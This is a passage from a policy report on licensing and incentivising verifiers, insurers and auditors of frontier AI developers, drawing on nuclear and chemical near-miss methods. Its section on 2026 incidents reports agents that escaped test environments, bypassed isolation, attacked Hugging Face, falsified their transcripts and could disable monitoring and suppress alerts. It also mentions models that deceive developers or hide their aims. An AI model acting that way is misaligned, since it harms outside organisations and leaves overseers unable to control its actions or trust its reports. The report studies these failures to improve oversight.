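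A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to submit their methods and show their independence from the AI industry. Some of the reporting rules are well designed. A verifier would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

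The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO verified fall short of acceptable mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, so verifiers have a good reason to document the problems they find.

The Under Secretary can revoke a licence after finding that the safeguards are inadequate, without waiting for a catastrophe. But to make that finding, the Under Secretary's staff would have to judge the residual risk of a frontier model, and supporters of IVOs started from the premise that officials are badly placed to judge this. The government would still need to hire experts under this design, though fewer of them.

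The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits. If a verified model causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and they must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its legal obligations is protected even from these suits. Without this protection, firms might refuse the work, because one judgment could bankrupt them. But the protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a verifier that was merely careless.

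### The Connecticut and California laws

Connecticut has enacted a smaller, voluntary scheme. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state will approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The pilot covers personal injury, property damage, privacy and other harms, not only catastrophes. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with metrics, target levels and a way to check whether verified models meet them.

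A company whose model passes can use the verification as evidence if someone sues it for an injury or property damage that the verification covers. It can't use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in amended form on September 9, 2026, is more modest still. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. AI Frontiers, which reported that the bill had failed, described a version that would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting an accredited body's standards. The final text contains no such protection. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's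 *SB 813* (2026), which names Fathom as the bill's source, the January version would have created a state commission on AI standards. The final law gives the job to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, which has until 2028 to set the criteria for designating IVOs.

| | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Connecticut | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Required for the largest developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
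| Who defines acceptable risk | Congress, in general terms | Each verifier, with the state's approval | The law has no definition |
| Grounds for removing a verifier include | Inadequate safeguards at a client | Harm from a verified model that reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods | Misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor standards, lapses in cybersecurity |
| Effect in court | Verifier mostly immune | Evidence in some private suits | Relevant but not conclusive |

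California's grounds for removing a verifier all concern the verifier's own conduct. The agency doesn't have to consider whether the verifier's clients caused any harm, so California has adopted the name "independent verification organization" without the accountability for outcomes that Hadfield, Clark and Ball had in mind. A verifier may also accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

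A companion law covers AI auditors more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law must join a public registry from 2029. People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. The summary of an earlier version described a 12-month ban after the audit, but the summary of the final version doesn't mention one. Without such a ban, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

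### A lax verifier will probably get away with it

Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $200 million in future profits, and the verifier can save $10 million a year by doing superficial work. Suppose also that superficial work leaves a 1% chance each year that a client causes a catastrophe and the verifier loses its licence. The expected loss is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a year, so a verifier that cares only about money will do superficial work. It has a 90% chance of keeping its licence for ten years. Careful work would be more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence were above 5% a year.

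A larger penalty wouldn't help much, because a verifier can't lose more than it has. If it has $200 million and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, a trillion-dollar fine is no worse for its owners than bankruptcy.

Competition can make this worse. If careful verifiers take six months and lax ones six weeks, developers that want a quick release will favour the lax ones. Developers can also benefit from verifiers' honest mistakes. Suppose Connecticut's pilot has five equally careful verifiers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe product. If their mistakes are independent, a company that quietly approached all five would have a 41% chance of finding at least one that would pass it.

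Some of the harms the pilot covers are common enough to reveal bad verifiers. If a verified product injures 30 people in a year when the target was five, the state will notice. But the state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after only 18 months, which may be enough time to count minor injuries but not rare disasters.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* partly accepts this point. It proposes mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for harms to people and property, and it acknowledges that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better.

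### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Credit rating agencies had government certification too, and their mistakes were discovered much sooner than an AI verifier's might be. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. According to Scholl, a bank that didn't get the top rating would go to a more compliant agency. The agencies gave top ratings to bundles that were much riskier than the ratings implied. An honest agency would have lost business immediately, but the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

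This is discouraging because an AI verifier would have far less feedback than a rating agency, which can compare its ratings with thousands of actual defaults. Investors also lose their own money when ratings are wrong, whereas most of the victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the verifier or the developer.

Defenders of private verification can point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. When Enron collapsed in 2001, Andersen's clients left and the firm soon went out of business, so losing a reputation can be a severe penalty. But Andersen lost its reputation only after one of the largest bankruptcies in American history, and Scholl notes that governments have since chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine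 of only $745,000.

AI verification could easily have the same problem. If only three firms can assess a frontier developer, revoking one firm's licence would send its clients to the other two, which may have no spare staff. The FRONTIER Act requires revocation once the Under Secretary finds that verified models fell short, but an official who fears the consequences could still avoid making that finding.

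### Paying auditors for what they catch

If regulators try to fix these incentives by paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, the policy could backfire, as *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows using a game-theory model.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses between good work, which costs it 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and poor work, which costs nothing and catches no unsafe companies. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have, but the government can't. A company can gain speed by neglecting safety, so some companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor. Over time, auditors and companies copy the strategies that earn the most.

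A bounty of 1.2 units would fail because it rewards auditors for catching unsafe behaviour but not for preventing it. A good auditor deters its clients from unsafe behaviour, so it finds nothing to report and ends up 1 unit worse off. A poor auditor earns and spends nothing. Auditors therefore learn to do poor work, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the payment back from any auditor that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A good auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 units, for a net gain of 0.2, while a poor auditor with unsafe clients loses the payment. In the simulations, many more auditors did good work under this scheme, although some still became complacent after their clients had behaved well for a while.

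The scheme depends heavily on the government discovering failures that auditors missed. In the model, it always does. If it discovered only one missed failure in 100, the payment would have to exceed 100 units for good work to be more profitable, because an auditor that did poor work would keep its money 99% of the time. Bova et al. accept that the government needs a strong capacity to monitor the market. When harms are rare, the government would have to check auditors' work directly.

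### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such checks can work comes from industrial pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state of Gujarat required certain plants to have an auditor measure their pollution every year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the old system for the next two years, and the researchers changed the rules for the other:

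- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

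The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. A government that copied only one of these might see much less improvement. Honest reports also mattered to the plants because the state could punish serious polluters, even by closing them. A developer that faces no consequences for a bad report may not change its practices.

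The engineers could judge each auditor without waiting for anyone to fall ill, because they compared two measurements of the same thing. A regulator could do the same with many of an AI auditor's findings. It could repeat an attack on a filter, draw its own sample of decisions to grant access to model weights, or interview staff the auditor claims to have interviewed. These repeat checks will do more to keep auditors honest than to make their risk estimates accurate, because nobody can measure the yearly probability of catastrophe the way an engineer measures soot.

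### Who should choose, pay and check the verifiers?

Assigning verifiers to developers would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that random assignment also ends the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate, since verifiers would get clients without having to be better than their rivals. A regulator could probably fix this by giving more assignments to verifiers that do well in repeat checks, so that they compete to impress the regulator instead of the developers. A harder problem is that there are few frontier developers and few qualified verifiers. After a few rounds, every verifier will have worked with every developer, and a verifier that annoys a developer this year may need its cooperation next year.

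Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, from which the regulator would pay the verifiers. This would especially help small verifiers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they test. But pooled funding does little on its own if developers can still choose their verifier, because verifiers would still depend on developers for work.

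A government could also inspect the auditors. The United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Every year the board reviews a selection of audits by each of the largest accounting firms, so it can find poor work before a client goes bankrupt. In the earlier example, a verifier could save $10 million a year by doing superficial work and had a 1% chance of losing a $200 million licence. If an inspector reviewed one in five of its yearly assessments and recognized superficial work half the time, the chance of exposure would rise to about 10%. The expected cost of superficial work would then be over $20 million a year, making careful work the better choice.

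Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of these checks, and an agency with a tight budget might order very few. Requiring the agency to repeat a random fifth of IVOs' work would be a small amendment and would probably do more good than the threat of revocation after a disaster. California can investigate alleged violations by registered auditors, but an inspector who waits for complaints will miss cases where the auditor and the developer are both happy with a superficial audit.

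Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would go further and make the government the primary examiner. Public examiners don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified information about spies and weapons programmes that private firms may never see. Banking provides a precedent, because government employees examine American banks. This also slightly weakens Ball's comparison of private governance to bank supervision.

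The drawbacks of public examiners are that governments can rarely match AI companies' salaries, and that a new administration can tell its examiners to be lenient with the industry. The government may also depend on a developer's models for defence or intelligence work. In a model by Bova et al., private auditors were much better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without slowing safe companies. This result applies to a stylised market where the government's payments to auditors already work, so it is weak evidence against public examiners.

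Private verification doesn't remove politics. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes private verification will keep factual questions separate from political decisions. Scholl answers that the facts about vaccine safety haven't kept vaccines out of politics.

A proposal in Lawfare would have an industry body oversee developers under government supervision, much as FINRA oversees American stockbrokers under rules that the government approves. The Frontier Model Forum, to which every major American developer except xAI belongs, could become that body if Congress gave it legal authority and made membership mandatory. Developers know the technology well, and each has some interest in preventing a rival from causing a disaster that brings strict regulation on them all, but they also share an interest in rules that aren't too expensive.

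These options can be combined. The regulator could reasonably assign the verifiers, pay them from a levy on developers, and have public inspectors repeat a random sample of their work. This could require a much smaller government team than examining every developer directly.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

AI Frontiers favors replacing the verifier with an insurer. If developers must carry liability insurance, an insurer that underestimates the danger pays for the mistake with its own capital. Insurers can charge careless developers more, require them to fix weaknesses before covering them, or refuse to cover them.

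Insurers have improved safety before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's closely packed wooden houses often burned down. The company spread fire-prevention practices, improved firefighting equipment and encouraged people to build with brick. Because fires were frequent, it could learn which houses burned and adjust its terms. By contrast, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. Some are excluding AI from their policies. CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents to supply this data. The database would help with common incidents such as data leaks, but it would contain no data on catastrophes until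 one happened.

An even bigger difficulty is that a catastrophe can cost far more than an insurer is able to pay. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion and covers a developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. If a thorough inspection programme cost $20 million a year and halved the risk, it would cut society's expected loss by $500 million a year but the insurer's by only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

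| Yearly figures | Society | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without inspections | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Saving from halving the risk | $500 million | $5 million |
| Saving minus the $20 million cost | $480 million | −$15 million |

If a harm costs $50 million and happens about once every five years, the insurer would bear the full expected loss of $10 million a year. Halving that risk would save the insurer exactly as much as halving the trillion-dollar risk. Mandatory insurance would therefore push developers to prevent moderate harms but give them too little reason to prevent the worst ones.

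Spreading the risk among many insurers raises the total amount they can pay, but AI losses could hit all of them at once. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, and a single flaw could harm them on the same day. By contrast, an insurer can cover many houses against fire with limited capital because fires in different cities are mostly independent.

An insurer may also underprice a rare risk for years and look very profitable. Before the 2008 crisis, the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on bundles of mortgage debt, and it needed a federal rescue when the losses arrived. Having its own capital at stake didn't make it careful enough. A developer would also choose and pay its insurer, and could look for the one that charged the least and asked the fewest questions.

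Governments have dealt with uninsurable losses before. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy private insurance for a first layer of losses. If losses exceed that layer, all the operators contribute to a second, and Congress decides what to do about anything larger. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes that private insurers can't absorb. The federal government also shares large terrorism losses with insurers, and a House bill would extend that programme (Congressional Record, 2026).

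Under a shared layer, each developer would owe money for its rivals' disasters, so it would want them to be careful. But a government backstop doesn't give the insurer a reason to prevent losses above its own layer, since taxpayers would cover them. The government could charge developers for the backstop, and charge the more dangerous ones more, but it would then have to estimate each developer's risk of catastrophe. Supporters of private verifiers and insurers hoped the government wouldn't have to make that judgement.

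## Whether near misses and warning signs can stand in for harms

Serious accidents usually happen only when several safeguards fail together, which is much rarer than a single safeguard failing. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and a monitor stops it a minute later, nobody is hurt, but the developer has learned that the environment can fail to contain the agent. An event like this, which could have led to serious harm but didn't, is called a near miss or precursor. Auditors can count near misses even when there have been no disasters, and may be able to use them to estimate how likely a disaster is.

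### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried for decades to use near misses and warning signs as stand-ins for harms. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The program is about damage to a reactor's core, which is very rare. Failures of pumps and generators are much more common, and plants have to report many of them.

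The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts turn a report into a probability:

1. A contractor screens the 100 to 200 reports that arrive each year against fixed criteria, such as whether the plant lost its outside power supply. About 85% drop out here.
2. An analyst works out what happened and which safeguards were unavailable at the time.
3. The analyst adjusts a risk model of that particular plant to match the event. The model contains the combinations of failures that lead to core damage, with a probability for each failure.
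4. The model gives the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to cool the reactor.
5. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant gets 30 days to comment if the result is above the threshold.

The result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't connect. Both failures have happened, so the analyst treats them as certain. If the other generator has a 5% chance of failing, and the crew then has a 4% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability is 5% × 4%, or 1 in 500. These inputs are invented, but the NRC calculated the same probability for a similar event at the Catawba plant in 1996, when operators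 took almost two and a half hours to connect a generator.

When a safeguard is broken but nothing else goes wrong, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose while the safeguard was out of service. Overlapping outages matter a lot. If one of a plant's two backup generators was broken for a month without anyone knowing, and the other was down for maintenance on five of those days, the plant had no working backup generator for those five days.

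An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1 million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio scored 6 in 1,000 in 2002 for a combination of problems, including a degraded reactor vessel head.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for the year. Plants filed 165 reports, and analysts examined 24 events from them and classed nine as precursors. The tenth came from an inspection finding at a plant that hadn't filed a report about it. Over the decade to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others, so a count of precursors would have been a poor measure of danger.

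An auditor of AI developers can copy the NRC's reasoning more easily than its numerical estimates. Engineers can put failure rates into a model of a plant because they regularly test its generators and pumps. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's escape leads to a catastrophe. The program is also meant mainly to judge the risk from all American plants together, whereas an auditor has to give an opinion on one developer. And the NRC leaves security-related reports out of the program, so its experience is mostly with equipment failures and honest mistakes, not with spies, criminals or AI agents that can look for the weakest safeguard.

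### Tiers of warning signs in the chemical industry

Refineries and chemical plants use a simpler system that doesn't require a probability for each event. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, sorts indicators of process safety into four tiers. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, rather than everyday injuries such as falls. The right-hand column of the table below suggests equivalents for an AI developer.

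| Tier | What a plant counts | What an AI developer might count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of dangerous material with serious consequences | Agents seriously harm an outside organisation |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Agents enter an outside system but do little damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening | Agents try to leave a test environment and a barrier stops them |
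| 4 | Lapses in discipline, such as overdue inspections | Staff leave alerts unread or postpone repairs to a barrier |

Events in the lower tiers are more common, so an auditor can learn from them sooner, but their connection to a disaster is less certain. Companies can compare themselves with each other fairly well on the top two tiers, but they mostly use the bottom two internally because sites differ in equipment and what they record.

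### Estimating serious events from boundary violations

Suppose a developer's agents cross a boundary 40 times a year, for example by reaching the internet from a test that should have been offline. Monitoring misses 5% of these violations, and 1% of the missed ones escalate into serious harm. The expected number of serious events is then

40 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.02 per year,

or one every 50 years. The auditor can count violations and can test the monitoring, but the 1% is a guess, because no missed violation has escalated yet. A tenfold error in the guess causes a tenfold error in the answer:

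| Share of missed violations that escalate | Serious events per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1% | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5 years |

The developer's own record can't narrow this range. Monitoring misses two violations a year, so three years yield only six cases. If none of the six escalated, the escalation rate could still be as high as 39% by the zero-event formula, or almost 0.8 serious events a year. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 missed violations with no escalation, or about 150 years of records.

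The first two numbers are also less certain than they look, because the developer can count only the violations it catches. A log of 38 violations in a year could mean that 40 occurred and monitoring missed 5% of them, or that 76 occurred and monitoring missed half. In the second case, 38 violations go unnoticed instead of 2, and the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.38 serious events a year.

An auditor who estimates the escalation rate from the violations that monitors caught will probably get a figure that is too low, because an agent that is good at avoiding monitors is likely to be good at doing damage too.

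The calculation is more reliable for comparisons. If the developer cuts the share of violations it misses from 5% to 2.5%, the estimate halves whatever the escalation rate is, as long as the violations it still misses aren't more dangerous than the ones it used to miss. Near misses can therefore be decent evidence that a control has made one route to disaster less likely, even though they don't show how likely the disaster is.

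### What the 2026 incidents reveal about controls

Incidents at frontier developers provided plenty of material for this kind of analysis in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, roughly 1,200 agents bypassed measures meant to isolate them from one another, about 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified their transcripts. METR's outside investigation gives similar numbers of agents. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

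The attack did real damage, but it is also a precursor to something worse. An analyst using the NRC's method would treat the isolation from the internet, the isolation between agents and the monitoring as having failed, and then ask which safeguards remained. Most of those seem to have been outside OpenAI's control, such as Hugging Face's defences. Because the three safeguards failed in the same incident, an auditor shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

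On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. No court has ruled on the case. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

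Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but OpenAI took the activity for part of the evaluation and let the tests continue. According to the article, after an outage on July 4, the company repaired its infrastructure and resumed testing three days later. If this account is accurate, the tool worked, but the people reading its output drew the wrong conclusion. An auditor who tested only whether the tool raised alerts would have passed it.

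OpenAI told the press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published.

KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its breaches in July and traced them to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The auditor should first ask about preparation, such as who checks a test environment before an agent enters it. The auditor should also find out when Anthropic first noticed each breach, because a violation that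 goes unnoticed for three months is much more dangerous than one a monitor catches in minutes.

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare portal, a government health website. California alleges that the agents accessed non-public data on Australian government sites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. LawAI writes that both incidents happened before the Hugging Face attack but came to light after it. An auditor who reviewed OpenAI's public record in late July would have seen one serious incident and might have treated it as a freak event.

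California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public, according to Infobae. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But International Business Times UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

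An auditor can't do much with the number alone. Eighty cases in 10,000 test runs would be far more worrying than 80 in 10 million, and a few of the cases may account for most of the danger, as in the nuclear data. To use the cases as evidence, the auditor would need to know what "lost control" means, who noticed each case, how long it lasted and what stopped it. If the allegation is true, though, such events are common enough to study, and the public has seen only about a third of them.

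### How near-miss counts can mislead

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The refinery's personal injury rates had looked good, and an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had wrongly relied on such rates as a sign of process safety. The rate of falls and cuts is almost useless for predicting whether a tower will overflow with flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had been involved in eight serious incidents in the decade to 2004, which were a better warning than the injury rates.

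An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that the risk of disaster has fallen. Offensive answers are easy to count and worth reducing, but they have little to do with whether an agent can escape or a thief can copy the model's weights. An indicator is useful for judging the risk of a disaster only if it measures a step toward that disaster.

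Another questionable shortcut is to assume a fixed ratio between small accidents and large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that every major injury comes with 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in the same proportion. Critics say that the ratio differs between hazards, and that many minor accidents could never have become major ones.

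The nuclear data also suggest that no such ratio exists. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC's program scored 262 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 above one in a million, and 166 of those (63%) above 1 in 10,000. In the decade to 2024, only two of 74 precursors (less than 3%) reached 1 in 10,000. Applying the old ratio to the recent total would have predicted 47 severe precursors instead of two, though changes in how analysts select and score events may explain part of the difference.

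Some disasters may come without warning signs. A spy might copy a model's weights on the first attempt without setting off an alarm. A person with most of a weapon design may need only one good answer from a chatbot. A model that conceals its aims might behave well until it has a good chance of succeeding. Agents' boundary violations are weak evidence about the risk of any of these, so an auditor who relies on near misses should specify which threats they are evidence about.

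Counts can also rise because safety has improved. Suppose a developer reduces violations from 60 a year to 40 and raises the share it detects from 50% to 90%. Its log goes from 30 violations to 36, so it looks worse even though violations fell by a third and undetected violations fell from 30 to 4.

Unlike a refinery's pipes, AI systems can also interfere with the monitoring used to count warning signs. The Associated Press reports that the state's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

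Small numbers also make trends hard to detect. The South Texas nuclear plant had one precursor in the program's history before 2024 and three more that year, yet the NRC found no statistically significant trend in precursors across the industry over the decade. A developer whose precursor count rises from two to four may have been unlucky.

Finally, people report less when reports get them into trouble. California's evidence against OpenAI includes a number that OpenAI itself supplied. The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But the state also wants the surrender of profits and a court order changing the company's practices, and the publicity harms the company too. Other developers may respond by defining "loss of control" more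 narrowly or looking for it less often.

If the state ignored 80 losses of control to avoid discouraging reports, the company would have less reason to prevent them. It would do better to punish concealment more heavily than disclosure. Aviation has a safe harbour that protects people who report incidents from sanctions, and LawAI suggests that the EU could adopt a softer version, in which regulators treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The same incentives apply within a company. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up, and if engineers don't report near misses, the auditor's list will be short even if the regulator is lenient.

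### What developers must report in California and the EU

Existing laws would have required developers to report few of these incidents to regulators. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, but LawAI explains that three of the law's four categories apply only after physical harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third category covers only catastrophes above the same thresholds as in the Illinois act.

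The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face attack might qualify, but the developer would have to make a difficult judgement about its own model. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents 80 times, report nothing and still comply with the law, as long as nobody was injured and it didn't think any deception had raised the risk of catastrophe. An auditor who checked only compliance with the reporting duty would find nothing wrong.

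The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the attack wasn't reportable. This gap exists because legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it after adding rules for the underlying models.

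The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that interpret the duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording, but neither document binds the courts. Another difficulty is that the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, and an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release carried out most of the attack. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on July 9, which gave the EU a clearer claim to a report.

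| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by an agent, with no physical harm | Often not reportable | Reportable on the Commission's non-binding reading |
| Near misses | Not reportable, apart from some deception by models | Unclear |
| Internal models | Covered if training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Uncertain |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, the most famous of the incidents, to the European AI Office. It didn't report the May incident at the Ruby registry, and LawAI writes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach.

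LawAI proposes that California require developers to report certain observable events whether or not anyone is hurt, including a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack and unauthorised access to unreleased weights. Observable events are a better trigger than a developer's opinion about catastrophic risk because an auditor can check whether they occurred. LawAI would also require developers to report near misses, keep evidence for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The detection requirement matters most because without it a developer could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California may act on some of these proposals, because an executive order has directed a state agency to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control.

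### Using near misses in an audit

Before interpreting any count of near misses or warning signs, an auditor should test detection by planting harmless simulated violations without warning the monitoring team, and record how many the team notices, how quickly, and how it responds. If the team catches 57 out of 60, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. The auditor should plant some of the violations during a hacking test, when staff are most likely to dismiss an alert as part of the exercise. The results will still tend to overstate how well the developer detects real violations, because a capable agent may hide them better than an auditor hides simulated ones.

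Several other rules follow from the problems above:

- Agree on what counts as a violation before looking at the log, and report violations per million hours of agent activity. Otherwise a developer that doubles its use of agents will look twice as dangerous, and one that narrows its definition will look safer.
- When a developer improves its monitoring, run the new monitor on last year's stored logs. If it finds many old violations that the previous monitor missed, some of the increase in the count comes from better detection.
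- Record who discovered each incident. If a victim or a journalist noticed it first, treat it as a failure of detection, even if the developer then responded well.
- Compare the developer's list with complaints from outside organisations, security tickets and private interviews with staff. The NRC found one of its ten precursors for 2024 without a report from the plant.
- Score each event by what still stood between it and serious harm. An agent that got past three barriers out of four deserves more attention than 20 agents that the first barrier stopped.

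An auditor who uses near misses to estimate the risk of serious harm should publish the escalation rate (the share of near misses that become serious harms) as a separate assumption, and show the result at a tenth of that rate and at ten times it. A regulator can then see that the estimate ranges from one serious event every 500 years to one every five years, and that another year of counting near misses will barely narrow that range.

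## Whether audited procedures reduce harm in other industries

Compliance audits benefit the public only if companies that follow good procedures cause less harm. Reviews of residual risk partly depend on the same assumption, because a reviewer who credits a developer for a control must believe the control works. Nobody can test this assumption against AI catastrophes, but factories and food plants harm enough people every year for researchers to test it there.

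### Inspections by lottery

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of a recent accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also usually fall after an especially bad year, whether or not an inspector comes.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't chosen. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs afterwards. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections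 reduced employment or sales.

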